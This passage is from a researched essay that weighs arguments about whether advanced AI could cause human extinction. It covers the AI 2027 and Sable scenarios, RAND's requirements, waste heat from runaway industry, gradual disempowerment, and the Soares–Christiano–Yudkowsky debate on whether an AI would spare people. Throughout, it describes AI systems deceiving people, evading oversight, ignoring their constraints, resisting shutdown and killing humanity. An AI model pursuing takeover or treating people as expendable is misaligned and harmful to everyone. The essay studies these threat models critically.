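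*AI 2027* has two endings, and everyone dies in one of them. The AI systems first win people's trust and build a robot economy with official approval. By 2030 humans have become an obstacle to their expansion, so the AI systems release an engineered plague that kills nearly everybody. Drones then kill the few survivors in bunkers and on submarines. *AI 2027* covers these survivors in part of one sentence, although most of RAND's doubts concern them.

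The AI in the book, called Sable, also starts a plague, but at that stage it still needs many people alive to work. The survivors come to rely on AI for treatment and to do the jobs of those who have died. Once machines can do all the work, Sable no longer needs people, and its growing industry eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable, so it doesn't have to hunt down survivors in places such as submarines.

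In *AI 2027*, the AI systems kill the last people deliberately, as a means to an end, because people are in the way, whereas the deaths at the end of the book are a side effect of growth. RAND's first requirement therefore fits *AI 2027* but not the book's ending. Both stories meet the requirement about maintainers, because the machines can already maintain themselves before the last people die.

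The book's scenario deals better with survivors, because heat reaches places that a search might miss. But it requires far more industry than exists today, whereas the drones in *AI 2027* need to find only a small number of people. Neither story is evidence that such a search or such industrial growth is possible. Vivid details also make a story easier to believe but less likely, because each one is another thing that has to happen.

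Larsen has since written a second set of scenarios, *AI 2040*, about different ways of governing AI. According to Scripps News, even the most optimistic one, in which the world reaches an agreement on AI and people settle space, ends with machines taking over at some vague point.

### Whether anyone can test the claim

Heidy Khlaaf objects to stories like these and asks for claims that people can prove or disprove. She told CNN that without that requirement, the argument starts to resemble a religious one. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the arguments are science fiction and that AI companies like them because they help with recruitment. That may be true of some companies, but an argument that helps with recruitment can still be correct.

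Larsen finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking somebody into making and releasing a virus, since many scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Soares thinks an AI might instead use an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubts that making a virus would be easy. He compares it to building with Lego without instructions, except that the pieces do not assemble themselves and one mistake in the order or the conditions can ruin everything. He says that if it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

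He also points out that designs for chemical weapons have been on the internet for years, yet such weapons are rare because governments control the supplies and police the people who want them.

These are good reasons to doubt that a present-day chatbot could enable someone to cause human extinction. They are less convincing for a system much better at laboratory work than any human, since the failures Xing describes come partly from what human scientists don't know. But even that system would have to run experiments and wait for cells to grow, and each failed attempt would give people another chance to notice.

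The usual reply is Soares' point that the method doesn't matter, because a weaker party can expect to lose without being able to predict a stronger one's exact moves. This holds only if the gap in ability is large and the contest is one that ability decides. A chess champion could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the child can always force a draw. Killing every human lies somewhere between chess and noughts and crosses in how much ability matters. More intelligence would clearly help an AI plan and deceive, but it is much less clear how far it would help the AI get around the time that experiments take or the number of places where people live. We also expect a champion to beat a club player at chess because we have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a superintelligence compete against anyone.

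For these reasons, the reply can show only that RAND's three scenarios do not cover every possibility, not that some fourth scenario would succeed. Khlaaf is right that the whole claim cannot be tested in advance.

Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, so Sienicki and Sienicki suggest testing the parts of a scenario. Researchers could measure how often people detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time, how often they stop it once detected, and how often essential services recover from a particular disruption. RAND's four requirements could be tested the same way. For example, researchers could check whether robots can repair a power station without help. Success would support the warnings, and continued failure after many years of effort would count against them.

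### Which requirements have changed in 2026

RAND finished its report before most of the recent progress in AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of the four requirements now look less demanding.

The evidence has grown most on whether AI can get into other systems, though mostly computer systems. RAND researchers, in a 2026 paper on AI incidents, list news reports of agents that hacked other agents inside companies, leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code. Senators from both parties have questioned OpenAI about a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Scripps News. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a swarm of agents might be capable of taking over the internet within months. Some experts told Gulf News that this was far-fetched because the internet is fragmented. Even if Amodei is right, the harm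 he described was billions of dollars in damage and perhaps attacks on power and water, which could kill people but would not come close to killing everyone. Khlaaf notes that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet.

The same list of incidents provides some evidence on persuasion. It includes cases where people caused security breaches by following directions from AI tools, which shows that people will act on what an AI tells them without checking it. It would be much harder to keep many people working on a deadly project for years without any of them realising what it is for.

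OpenAI disclosed in September that an unreleased model had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints" on its work. If a system ignores its limits to finish a task, its developers don't fully control it. But neither this incident nor any on RAND's list shows that an AI had the objective of killing anyone.

AI's ability to survive without human maintainers has changed least. The RAND team wrote that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down, which is still true. Without people, robots would have to mine fuel, replace transformers, make computer chips and repair one another. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his target dates for selling the Optimus robot to consumers, and nobody has robots that can build more robots without people.

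This could change faster than the history of robotics suggests, because the same advances that improve chatbots may also improve the software that controls machines. In a paper on how robots and advanced AI are converging, RAND researchers warn that a software update could one day be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. The warning assumes that millions of such robots will have been built. Another RAND publication uses a scenario in which an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. The scenario is meant to help officials think through a crisis and is not evidence that any AI can do this.

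According to Axios, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly found that today's systems as a whole are incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

Soares expects AI to stop needing human maintainers without anyone noticing when it happens. He thinks humanity will "silently cross the point of no return" once robots can build power stations, and factories that make more robots, because people could no longer count on AI needing them. He could be wrong about how soon that will be, but companies are trying to build such robots for ordinary commercial reasons. If they succeed, an AI will no longer need its own plan for surviving without people, because the companies will have built the robots it needs.

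## How extinction could happen without anyone intending it

Once machines can build power stations and more machines, an AI could run an industrial economy without people. It might then kill everyone without intending to, as a farmer kills the snails in a marsh by draining it.

### The atoms remark

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave this argument its best-known form when he remarked that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Writers usually trace the remark to Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a later exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky said that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost for an AI that makes paper clips, because the AI gives up the paper clips it could have made from them.

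Taken literally, this is a weak reason to kill anyone. All the people now alive weigh about 400 million tonnes, roughly a fifth of the steel the world makes in a year. An AI that wanted bodies as raw material would also have to collect them, and it would probably stop once the remaining people were too scattered to be worth the effort.

The remark is more convincing when applied to the things people need. The average person depends on more than half a hectare of farmland and pasture, on rain, and on a fairly narrow range of temperatures. An AI could take all of these away without touching anybody. The deaths would be a side effect by the test for intention described earlier. The AI would build the same factories even if everyone were certain to die of something else.

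This could cause extinction only under several conditions. The AI must control mines, factories and power stations that people can no longer switch off, and its machines must be able to make more machines without human help. It must also keep seeking more resources, and do much of its building on Earth before it moves into space. And it must give human survival so little weight that it won't leave people some land and a tolerable climate, even if doing so would take very little of its resources.

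People use about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts, of power. Covering all of Earth's land with today's solar panels, which turn about 20% of sunlight into electricity, would supply roughly 5,000 TW. If the AI relied on panels on the ground, energy use would reach that level after only eight doublings, leaving no farms or forests. An AI that built enough collectors around the Sun could leave the land alone, but the Earth would freeze in their shadow.

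### Waste heat

The AI could avoid both problems by using nuclear fusion, but then heat would limit how much energy it could use. Nearly all the energy anyone uses ends up as heat, whether it runs a kettle or a computer.

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight, 6,000 times as much energy as people use. Waste heat would equal that sunlight after energy use doubled about twelve and a half times, since twelve doublings would multiply today's use by 4,096 and thirteen by 8,192. The starting figure hardly matters. The physicist Thomas Murphy uses 18 TW in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), and *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts human heat output at 23 TW, a difference of only about a third of a doubling.

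Murphy shows what this would do to the temperature. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If h is waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight, his equation for the average surface temperature in kelvin comes to about:

T = 255 × (1 + h)^(1/4) + 33

The 33 is a simple allowance for greenhouse gases. Today h is almost zero, so T is 288 kelvin, or 15°C. When waste heat equals sunlight, h is 1 and the average temperature is about 63°C. Roughly one more doubling of waste heat would bring the average to the boiling point of water.

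Faster economic growth doesn't change the number of doublings, but it brings the date forward because each doubling takes less time. The table below applies Murphy's equation to different growth rates, starting from 20 TW.

| Time for energy use to double | Warming of about 1.4°C (7 doublings) | Warming of about 10°C (10 doublings) | Waste heat equals sunlight, warming of about 48°C (12.5 doublings) |
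|---|---|---|---|
| 70 years (1% growth a year) | 490 years | 700 years | 880 years |
| 30 years (2.3% growth a year) | 210 years | 300 years | 380 years |
| 10 years | 70 years | 100 years | 125 years |
| 2 years | 14 years | 20 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 7 years | 10 years | 13 years |

The 30-year row is close to the rate at which human energy use grew over the past century. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) finds that a planet like the Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1% a year, whether the energy came from the planet or its star. This is similar to the result in the slowest row.

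Nobody knows how quickly an economy of self-copying machines could grow. If it doubled every year, which would be far outside historical experience, people would have little warning. After seven years, its waste heat would have warmed the planet by about as much as greenhouse gases have so far. The warming would reach 10°C after ten years and about 35°C after twelve.

The air and oceans would carry waste heat to every fishing village and research station, so, as with the greenhouse gases in RAND's study, nobody would have to find the last survivors. A bunker can cool itself only by pumping heat into its surroundings, which becomes harder as they get hotter. People in the coldest places would last longest, but two doublings of energy use would raise the warming from 10°C to 35°C. If energy use doubled every two years, people who fled to Antarctica when the warming reached 10°C would have about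 four years before it reached 35°C.

### Losing influence without a takeover

The heat argument starts with an AI that people already can't switch off. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without a plot or a sudden jump in AI ability. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers' pay makes up about 60% of the American economy and consumer spending about 70%, so companies mostly sell to people who earned their money by working. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

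If AI systems do the same work more cheaply, each company has a reason to replace its staff, and loses business to competitors if it refuses. Governments then raise more of their money from AI companies and less from workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Solving one problem may also make another worse. If a government taxed AI profits to pay everybody an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. As with the forty farms upstream of the village, each decision might be sensible, but together they might lead to disaster.

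The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, because AI companies outbid them for land and energy or because supplying goods for people is no longer profitable. In the paper's simplified projection, wages rise at first and collapse before machines can do everything, so many people might feel prosperous until quite late.

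Kulveit and colleagues write that people's loss of influence "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", but they argue much more fully for the loss of influence than for the deaths. They compare people who have lost all economic influence to cattle on an industrial farm, but farmers keep cattle alive because cattle are worth money, and in this scenario people no longer would be. Horses may be a better comparison. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, although nobody had set out to get rid of them. Many of the remaining horses had owners who simply liked them.

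The argument also doesn't explain how the last survivors would die. Subsistence farmers don't starve because food has become expensive. They would die only if something took their land or ruined their climate. Losing economic influence could therefore kill a great many people, but to kill everyone it would probably have to lead to something like the industrial expansion described above. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, likewise describes people who cannot afford basic survival needs, but this falls far short of showing that nobody would survive.

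### Industries that no longer need people

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *TASRA*, argues explicitly that automation could lead to human extinction. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), he imagines companies automating one industry after another until those industries can sustain each other without human workers or customers. Mines would supply factories that build robots to work in the mines. Pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict would then kill everyone. *TASRA* describes a similar "production web" of companies that have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

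Critch thinks there is about a 35% chance that humanity goes extinct because people lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligences (AI systems able to do most mental work a person can). He sees another 50% chance of extinction through this slower process, in which case he thinks the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. These figures are his personal judgement rather than calculations from data.

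In his version, extinction is partly intended. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept machines replacing humanity and to gain power from the process until they die too. Some of them would foresee extinction and tolerate it as a side effect of something else they wanted. But he has also met AI developers who think humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive, and they might want extinction for its own sake. In both cases, the AI systems could be doing exactly what their owners asked, so making AI obedient would not prevent extinction.

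### Measuring the loss of influence

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make this kind of loss measurable. Moon also co-wrote RAND's extinction report. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In this theory, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to do so. Moon and Boudreaux track how large the minimal coalitions are, who belongs to them, and how they are distributed.

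On a five-person water board that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. If an AI takes one seat, six of the ten include it. If it takes three seats and votes them together, it can decide everything, however the two remaining people vote. Similarly, in the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides every question.

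The board could also lose its power while people held all five seats, if an AI chose which proposals they saw. Boudreaux calls this agenda control in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), and says it would be practically invisible. He thinks the eventual loss of power could be irreversible because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly.

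Moon and Boudreaux argue only that humans would lose control, which need not lead to extinction. For example, a water board run by an AI might supply excellent water for centuries. Kulveit and colleagues treat extinction as a plausible consequence of losing influence, and only Critch expects it.

### Bystanders in a conflict between AI systems

Critch's list of causes includes armed conflict, which can kill people who are nobody's enemy. In June 1938 the Chinese Nationalist army broke the dikes of the Yellow River to slow the advancing Japanese. By most estimates the flood killed several hundred thousand Chinese civilians, though the army did not want to kill them. AI systems fighting over land or computing power might likewise kill all of humanity without wanting to.

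For a war between AI systems to cause human extinction unintentionally, at least two of them would need their own armies and factories, and people would have to be too weak to stop them. The damage would also have to cover the whole planet, which is the hardest condition to meet. A war usually has particular targets and eventually ends, so people elsewhere would have a good chance of surviving. Weapons that harm only living things would be of little use against machines. People would be in most danger from attacks on something that they and the machines both need. For example, smoke thick enough to shut down an enemy's solar panels would also ruin crops.

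A race could be more dangerous than a war because it might have no natural end. Suppose two rival AI systems double their industry every year, and both give human survival a little weight. If one stops growing to protect the climate and the other carries on, its industry will be half the size of its rival's after one year and an eighth after three. An AI that fears attack would have a reason to keep growing, even if both rivals would prefer a cooler world in which people survive. This is the only case in this section that could happen even if the AI systems cared about human survival.

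Kulveit and colleagues cite a conclusion from research on competition between states: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." They also cite Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that evolutionary pressure would favour selfish AI systems and that this could lead to human extinction. But competition doesn't always prevent agreement. Rival AI systems might be better than governments at checking whether the other side was keeping a promise, or they might expand into space instead of fighting over the Earth.

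### Why the process might stop

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, as though people would see a catastrophe coming and do nothing. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 demanded protection from AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to diverge because their institutions differ so much, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global loss of human influence.

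They anticipate some of this in their paper, where they expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion, and AI-run security forces to predict unrest and stop it. Resistance could then be even harder than it was for the machine-breakers of 1811, who lost to human soldiers.

A strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers, so resistance would work best early, when the harm is hardest to see. A country that kept people in charge would also share an atmosphere with countries that had not, so it would somehow have to stop their factories as well as its own. Even so, Jedlička is right that a scenario without serious opposition omits something that has accompanied many other large changes in technology, though he doesn't claim that the opposition would win.

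Owners and voters might also stop the process before it became dangerous. A reader commenting on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power, and would have years to use AI to understand what was happening. This is a serious difficulty for any slow route to extinction. Nearly all shareholders and ministers would want to live, and if AI systems still obeyed them, they could order the systems to stop.

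Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership may not be enough to keep power. They cite English landowners, who held a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. But the landowners lost only their influence, and most of their descendants lived comfortably enough. Critch told another reader that people must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction, and he gives humanity about a 15% chance of surviving. That reader had also objected that technology advanced enough for this process would probably kill everyone sooner in some other way. Critch agreed about extinctions that finish within a decade, but his slower process could take until 2050.

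Growth could also stop long before heat became a problem. Murphy made his boiling-point calculation to show that growth on this scale "cannot happen". He thinks human energy use will more likely peak and then decline, perhaps within decades, as population growth slows and fossil fuels run down. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, found that waste heat in their model either never limited the economy or did so within a few hundred years, depending on which plausible assumptions they used.

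These forecasts are for a human economy. A machine economy would not depend on birth rates, but it would still need materials and places to build. Ten doublings would require about as much heat as seven million large nuclear reactors produce, and the world has around 440 reactors today. An AI might also achieve its goals long before it built that many.

An AI could manage the heat too. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* uses a model in which long-run growth requires doing something about waste heat. The AI could block some of the sunlight, but this works only up to a point. After ten doublings, it would have to block about 17% of the sunlight to keep the temperature where it is now. Once waste heat equalled today's sunlight, it would have to block all of it, leaving the planet at a comfortable temperature but completely dark.

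Moving industry into space would be a better solution, and an AI might choose it to keep its own computers cool. But many machines can work in heat that would kill a person within hours. An AI that looked after only its equipment could let the Earth become far too hot for people.

### Unintended extinction and RAND's finding

These routes mostly don't contradict RAND's finding that extinction would require an actor who seeks it, because that finding applies only while people are still in control. The heat case starts when governments can no longer shut down factories, and wars and races between independent AI systems also start after people have lost control.

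Gradual disempowerment starts in today's world and could lead to machines running the world without anyone seeking extinction. But it is weakest at explaining how the last survivors would die, which was RAND's main concern.

These deaths would be less accidental than the word "unintended" can suggest. An AI capable of managing a planet's industry could certainly predict the planet's temperature, since Murphy's equation is simple. It would foresee the deaths as it built each new power station. It could stop, so continuing would be a choice not to prevent them. In a race between AIs, stopping would be much less useful, because an AI's rivals could still overheat the Earth.

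## Whether a capable AI would have reason to kill everyone

An AI that ran the planet's industry could slow industrial growth to keep the Earth habitable, or house people in cooled shelters. Whether it would do either depends on what it would gain and lose from people's deaths, and how much it cared about them.

### What an AI would gain from killing people

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives two reasons why an AI indifferent to people would kill them. The first is that the AI would gain from using the Earth's resources, as long as they were worth more than the effort of getting them. People often object that the Earth holds a tiny part of the solar system's energy and matter, so an AI could mine asteroids and leave us alone. Soares replies that it could use both the asteroids and the Earth.

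Soares's second reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if humans alone could not. The first AI could protect itself by securing everything it owns against any future rival, or by watching people closely enough to stop them from building one, even if they tried to evade surveillance. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier.

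These deaths would be a means rather than a side effect, so an AI that followed this second argument would be seeking extinction in RAND's sense.

But building a rival superintelligence takes not only clever people but also huge numbers of advanced computer chips, which only a handful of factories can make, and power stations to run them. An AI could seize or destroy those and leave the population unable to build a competitor. It would have to keep anyone from rebuilding them in secret, but a chip factory is much harder to hide than a person.

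People sometimes point to cows as evidence that the powerful don't always exterminate the weak. Soares answers that cows survive because we don't yet know how to turn the same materials into something we want more. If laboratories learn to grow good, cheap meat, cow numbers may fall as horse numbers did after the car arrived. Similarly, an AI might trade with people only until it could turn their resources into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needs no payment.

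The horse comparison explains a population collapse better than it explains extinction, since some people still kept horses because they liked them. Soares accepts this and says an AI that enjoyed having humans around wouldn't kill them. But horses had many possible owners with different tastes, while one dominant AI might have only one set of tastes.

An AI that has not yet won control has a more urgent reason to kill. In a 2023 comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano suggests that weak AI systems might carry out threats to force people to back down, or might kill people because it is hard to be sure otherwise that they pose no threat. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on deaths from AI takeover, adds that an AI with a shaky hold on power might kill most people to keep it. Failed takeover attempts could also be deadly. If many different rogue AIs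 were active, it would be more likely that at least one of them would benefit from something like a pandemic.

An AI might also end up with aims that concern people directly. Developers train AI systems on human writing and human approval, so people are part of almost everything these systems learn. For instance, if an AI wanted nobody ever to disapprove of it, killing everyone would achieve that aim. Greenblatt thinks an active wish to kill people is possible but unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans alive now.

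### What it would lose

The most obvious thing an AI would lose by killing everyone is human labour, which is why Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares' book, keeps many people alive after its plague. But this reason to spare people lasts only until machines can do the work, and it never applies to everyone. An AI that needs electrical engineers also needs the farmers who feed them, but it doesn't need people on a remote island who trade with neither group.

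Human allies are also useful to an AI during a transitional period, and Greenblatt mentions that killing fewer people might help it keep them. A government that expects to share power with an AI may help it a great deal, but would probably stop if the AI began killing its citizens.

Curiosity gives an AI less reason to keep humans alive than it might seem. Humans are the only species known to have built an AI, so an AI might want to study them, and Carl Shulman lists their value to science among the considerations that Soares leaves out. However, *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats curiosity as just one way to get a creature to learn. An AI could instead seek out useful information as a deliberate strategy, and lose interest once it had learned enough. It might also settle for recordings, DNA and a few dozen live humans,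 which would avoid extinction in the strict sense.

People might try to bargain with an AI while it still needed them, letting it grow more powerful in return for a share of the future. The supplement argues that this would fail because nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, and nobody can read an AI's mind well enough to tell a lasting commitment from a false one. It compares people to a buyer offered a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 to them if it works and nothing if it doesn't. If the buyer can't tell working cars from broken ones, the purchase is worthwhile only if at least 80% of the cars work. Even a sincere AI might change its mind as it matured, much as adults rarely feel bound by promises they made at age four.

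The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he proposes training AI systems to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. An AI with an even chance of seizing the world might then prefer a guaranteed income. This would give it a reason not to attempt a takeover, but would do little for people once a takeover had succeeded.

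### What sparing people would cost

Once people can't threaten an AI and are of no use to it, whether it has reason to kill them depends mostly on how many resources it would give up by sparing them. Christiano guesses that an AI could increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing humans.

Keeping people alive would hinder an AI mostly by delaying it. Industrial expansion at full speed would wreck the climate people need, so an AI that wanted them to live would have to build more slowly or move more of its work into space. Christiano thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt says it would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

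A month's delay matters only because the universe is expanding, which steadily moves distant galaxies out of reach. If the resources an AI could ever reach shrink by about one part in five billion each year, it would lose about one part in 60 billion of them by waiting a month. These guesses are about technology nobody has built, so they could be badly wrong. But even if the delay were a century, the AI would lose only one part in 50 million.

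Guarding people would also take little energy. Shulman replied to Soares that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using little energy compared with what the human's own body uses, and that the guards could also run the places where people lived. A human body uses about 100 watts, so the bodies of all living people together use about 830 billion watts, or roughly two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. If food, housing and guards took a hundred times as much, the total would still be about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

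This makes the rival-superintelligence argument much weaker when the AI already commands the solar system. Soares may be right that killing people takes fewer resources than watching them, but both take so few that a slight preference could decide which the AI does.

The choice can be written as an inequality. Let c be the share of its resources that the AI gives up by sparing people. Let w be the weight it puts on their survival, measured as the largest share of its resources it would give up to keep them alive. If killing everyone is worth 1 to the AI, sparing them is worth 1 − c + w, so it spares them if:

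w > c

Suppose c, the share of an AI's resources needed to spare humanity, is one billionth. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for human survival would spare people, since that is a thousand times what is needed. An AI willing to give up only a ten-trillionth would kill them, even if c were at the bottom of Christiano's range. For an indifferent AI, the share it is willing to give up, w, is zero, so it would kill them however small c was.

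The simple version leaves out the reasons in the two lists above. Let u be the value of people to the AI as workers, allies or objects of study, and let r be the share of its resources it expects to lose because people might fight it or build a rival. The AI then spares people if w + u > c + r. Shulman's guards raise c slightly and lower r a lot.

An AI could also choose how much to spare. According to Greenblatt, preserving the Earth's environment would take the most resources, and letting the oceans boil while keeping people in shelters would take fewer. Scanning people's brains and running the scans on computers would take the least, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources or less. An AI with a very small w might therefore preserve people only as scans, which would leave humanity extinct in the strict sense.

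### When the price rises

These estimates of tiny losses assume a patient AI with no competitors. Greenblatt points out that slight concern for people may not be enough if a month's delay would lose the AI much more than one part in a million of what it values, and even a little impatience would make the loss that large. An AI that valued things 1% less for each year it had to wait, a far lower rate than most people apply to their own money, would lose about one part in 1,200 from a month's delay.

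But an impatient AI also has less to gain from a takeover that would take years, and more reason to accept whatever people offer it now.

Protecting people would take a much larger share of an AI's resources if it were racing a rival. Suppose two AI systems have industries that are the same size and double every year. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up about 6% smaller than its rival. If the two later divide everything in proportion to their size, it gets 48.6% instead of 50%, a loss of nearly 3% of what it would otherwise have had. That is almost 30 million times the highest figure Christiano gave. If the larger AI can defeat the smaller one and take everything, the smaller one could lose all it has because of the pause.

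| Situation | Share of its resources the AI loses by sparing people |
|---|---|
| One month's delay, patient AI with no rival | 1 in 60 billion |
| A century's delay, patient AI with no rival | 1 in 50 million |
| One month's delay, AI that discounts the future by 1% a year | 1 in 1,200 |
| One month's delay, rival that doubles every year | 1 in 35 |
| One month's delay, rival that doubles every month | 1 in 3 |

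Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because moving a few days faster can greatly increase one AI's share of resources even though it adds almost nothing to the total available to all of them. Soares replied that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

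Rivals might also agree to slow down together. The supplement describes a 2014 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on programs that can read each other's code. One of them, called FairBot, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. AI systems that could inspect each other this thoroughly could hold one another to a month's pause. But as one reader of Soares' essay observed, they could also agree to split the universe among themselves and leave humanity out. An agreement between AIs would lower c again but would not raise w.

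An AI might also care enough about people to use the resources needed to keep them alive, but neglect to do so. Greenblatt notes that human organisations almost never do a good job of tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work. He thinks an AI in charge of a vast industrial expansion would probably do better.

### Why a small price may still be too much

Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that AIs would not leave us alone just because the solar system is large, which is a reason many people give for expecting them to. He imagines AIs that surround the Sun with energy collectors. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the AIs would lose only that share of their energy by letting the light through. The same share of the $170 billion then held by Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire, is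 about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would hardly notice it was gone.

Yudkowsky's figure is the least sunlight the AIs could give up to leave Earth all of its own. Because the Sun is a disc in our sky rather than a point, a plain hole in a shell at Mercury's distance would have to take up about one part in 70,000 of the shell to let all of Earth's sunlight through. Most of the light passing through the hole would miss Earth, and the AIs would lose that light too unless they built more collectors further out to catch it.

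Readers objected to the comparison with Arnault. One pointed out that he has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another thought he would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. A third said that humanity is asking only to keep something it already has, which is easier to grant than a gift. Yudkowsky had written that Arnault could certainly spend $77 on a particular expensive cookie, but that whether he did would depend almost entirely on whether he wanted to. Arnault's fortune would cover about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he might spend $77 on.

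Yudkowsky is right about the argument he is attacking, because a tiny c doesn't help us if w is zero. But this doesn't refute Christiano, who argues that when c is so small, even a trace of concern for us could lead an AI to spare us, so the debate should be about whether an AI would have any. Soares later added a note to his essay saying that it explains only why a truly indifferent AI would kill us.

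People also couldn't count on trading with an AI for the sunlight they need. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade in hot dogs and buns saves the more productive country one of its 26 hours of work and the less productive country five of its 50. This assumes that both countries survive and keep their land. When Europeans reached the Americas, they often found the land more profitable than trade with the people who lived on it. An AI that could get more out of our sunlight than we could offer in exchange would do better to take the sunlight.

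An AI satisfied with a small amount of energy would have no need to take more. Yudkowsky argues that developers won't stop at an AI like that. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Greenblatt similarly argues that in a world with several AIs, one that wants rapid growth is enough to cause it, unless the others can persuade or force that AI to stop.

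### Whether an AI would care a little

Christiano finds it hard to see how anyone could be confident that an AI would give people less than a trillionth of its concern. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he argues that we would spend more than that on things like helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods we are fairly sure don't exist. Minds seem to pick up preferences in a messy way, and he can't think of any intelligent system that would reliably not care at all about the civilisation that created it.

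An AI that cared slightly about people would still have reason to kill them if doing so gained it something it wanted more. Most people would rather chickens didn't suffer, but humanity kills more than 70 billion of them a year because it wants the meat more. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay applied this to an AI that would pay one dollar for your survival. If the economy were taking the Earth apart, air and food would have to be manufactured at great expense, and a dollar wouldn't buy much of either.

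Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would care about humans in a way that helped them. Another page of their supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, suggests that an AI that liked humans might alter them, as people who love nature might remove its cruellest parasites if they could. An AI that wanted to grant wishes might grant one person's wish for humanity to be destroyed. An AI that counted all animals as people might build a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous animals.

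Some of these outcomes would be extinction, but in many of them people would survive in a world they had little say in. The examples are therefore better evidence that the future would be bad than that everyone would die. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. Soares told Christiano that he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he doesn't count being replaced by an improved copy as survival.

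Neither side has much evidence. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have been able to study, and they show some kindness to weaker creatures. AI systems learn from human writing, so they might pick up some of that kindness. Soares expects that making an AI care about us even a tiny amount, in a way that lasted as it became more capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. If he is right, most AIs capable of a takeover would either not care about us at all or care in a way too strange to help us.

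### Trade with other powers

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone else would offer it something in return. In the simplest version of this argument, the offer would come from aliens the AI might one day meet. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared humanity to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store. The owner may think it worthless but keep it in case a collector someday wants to buy it.

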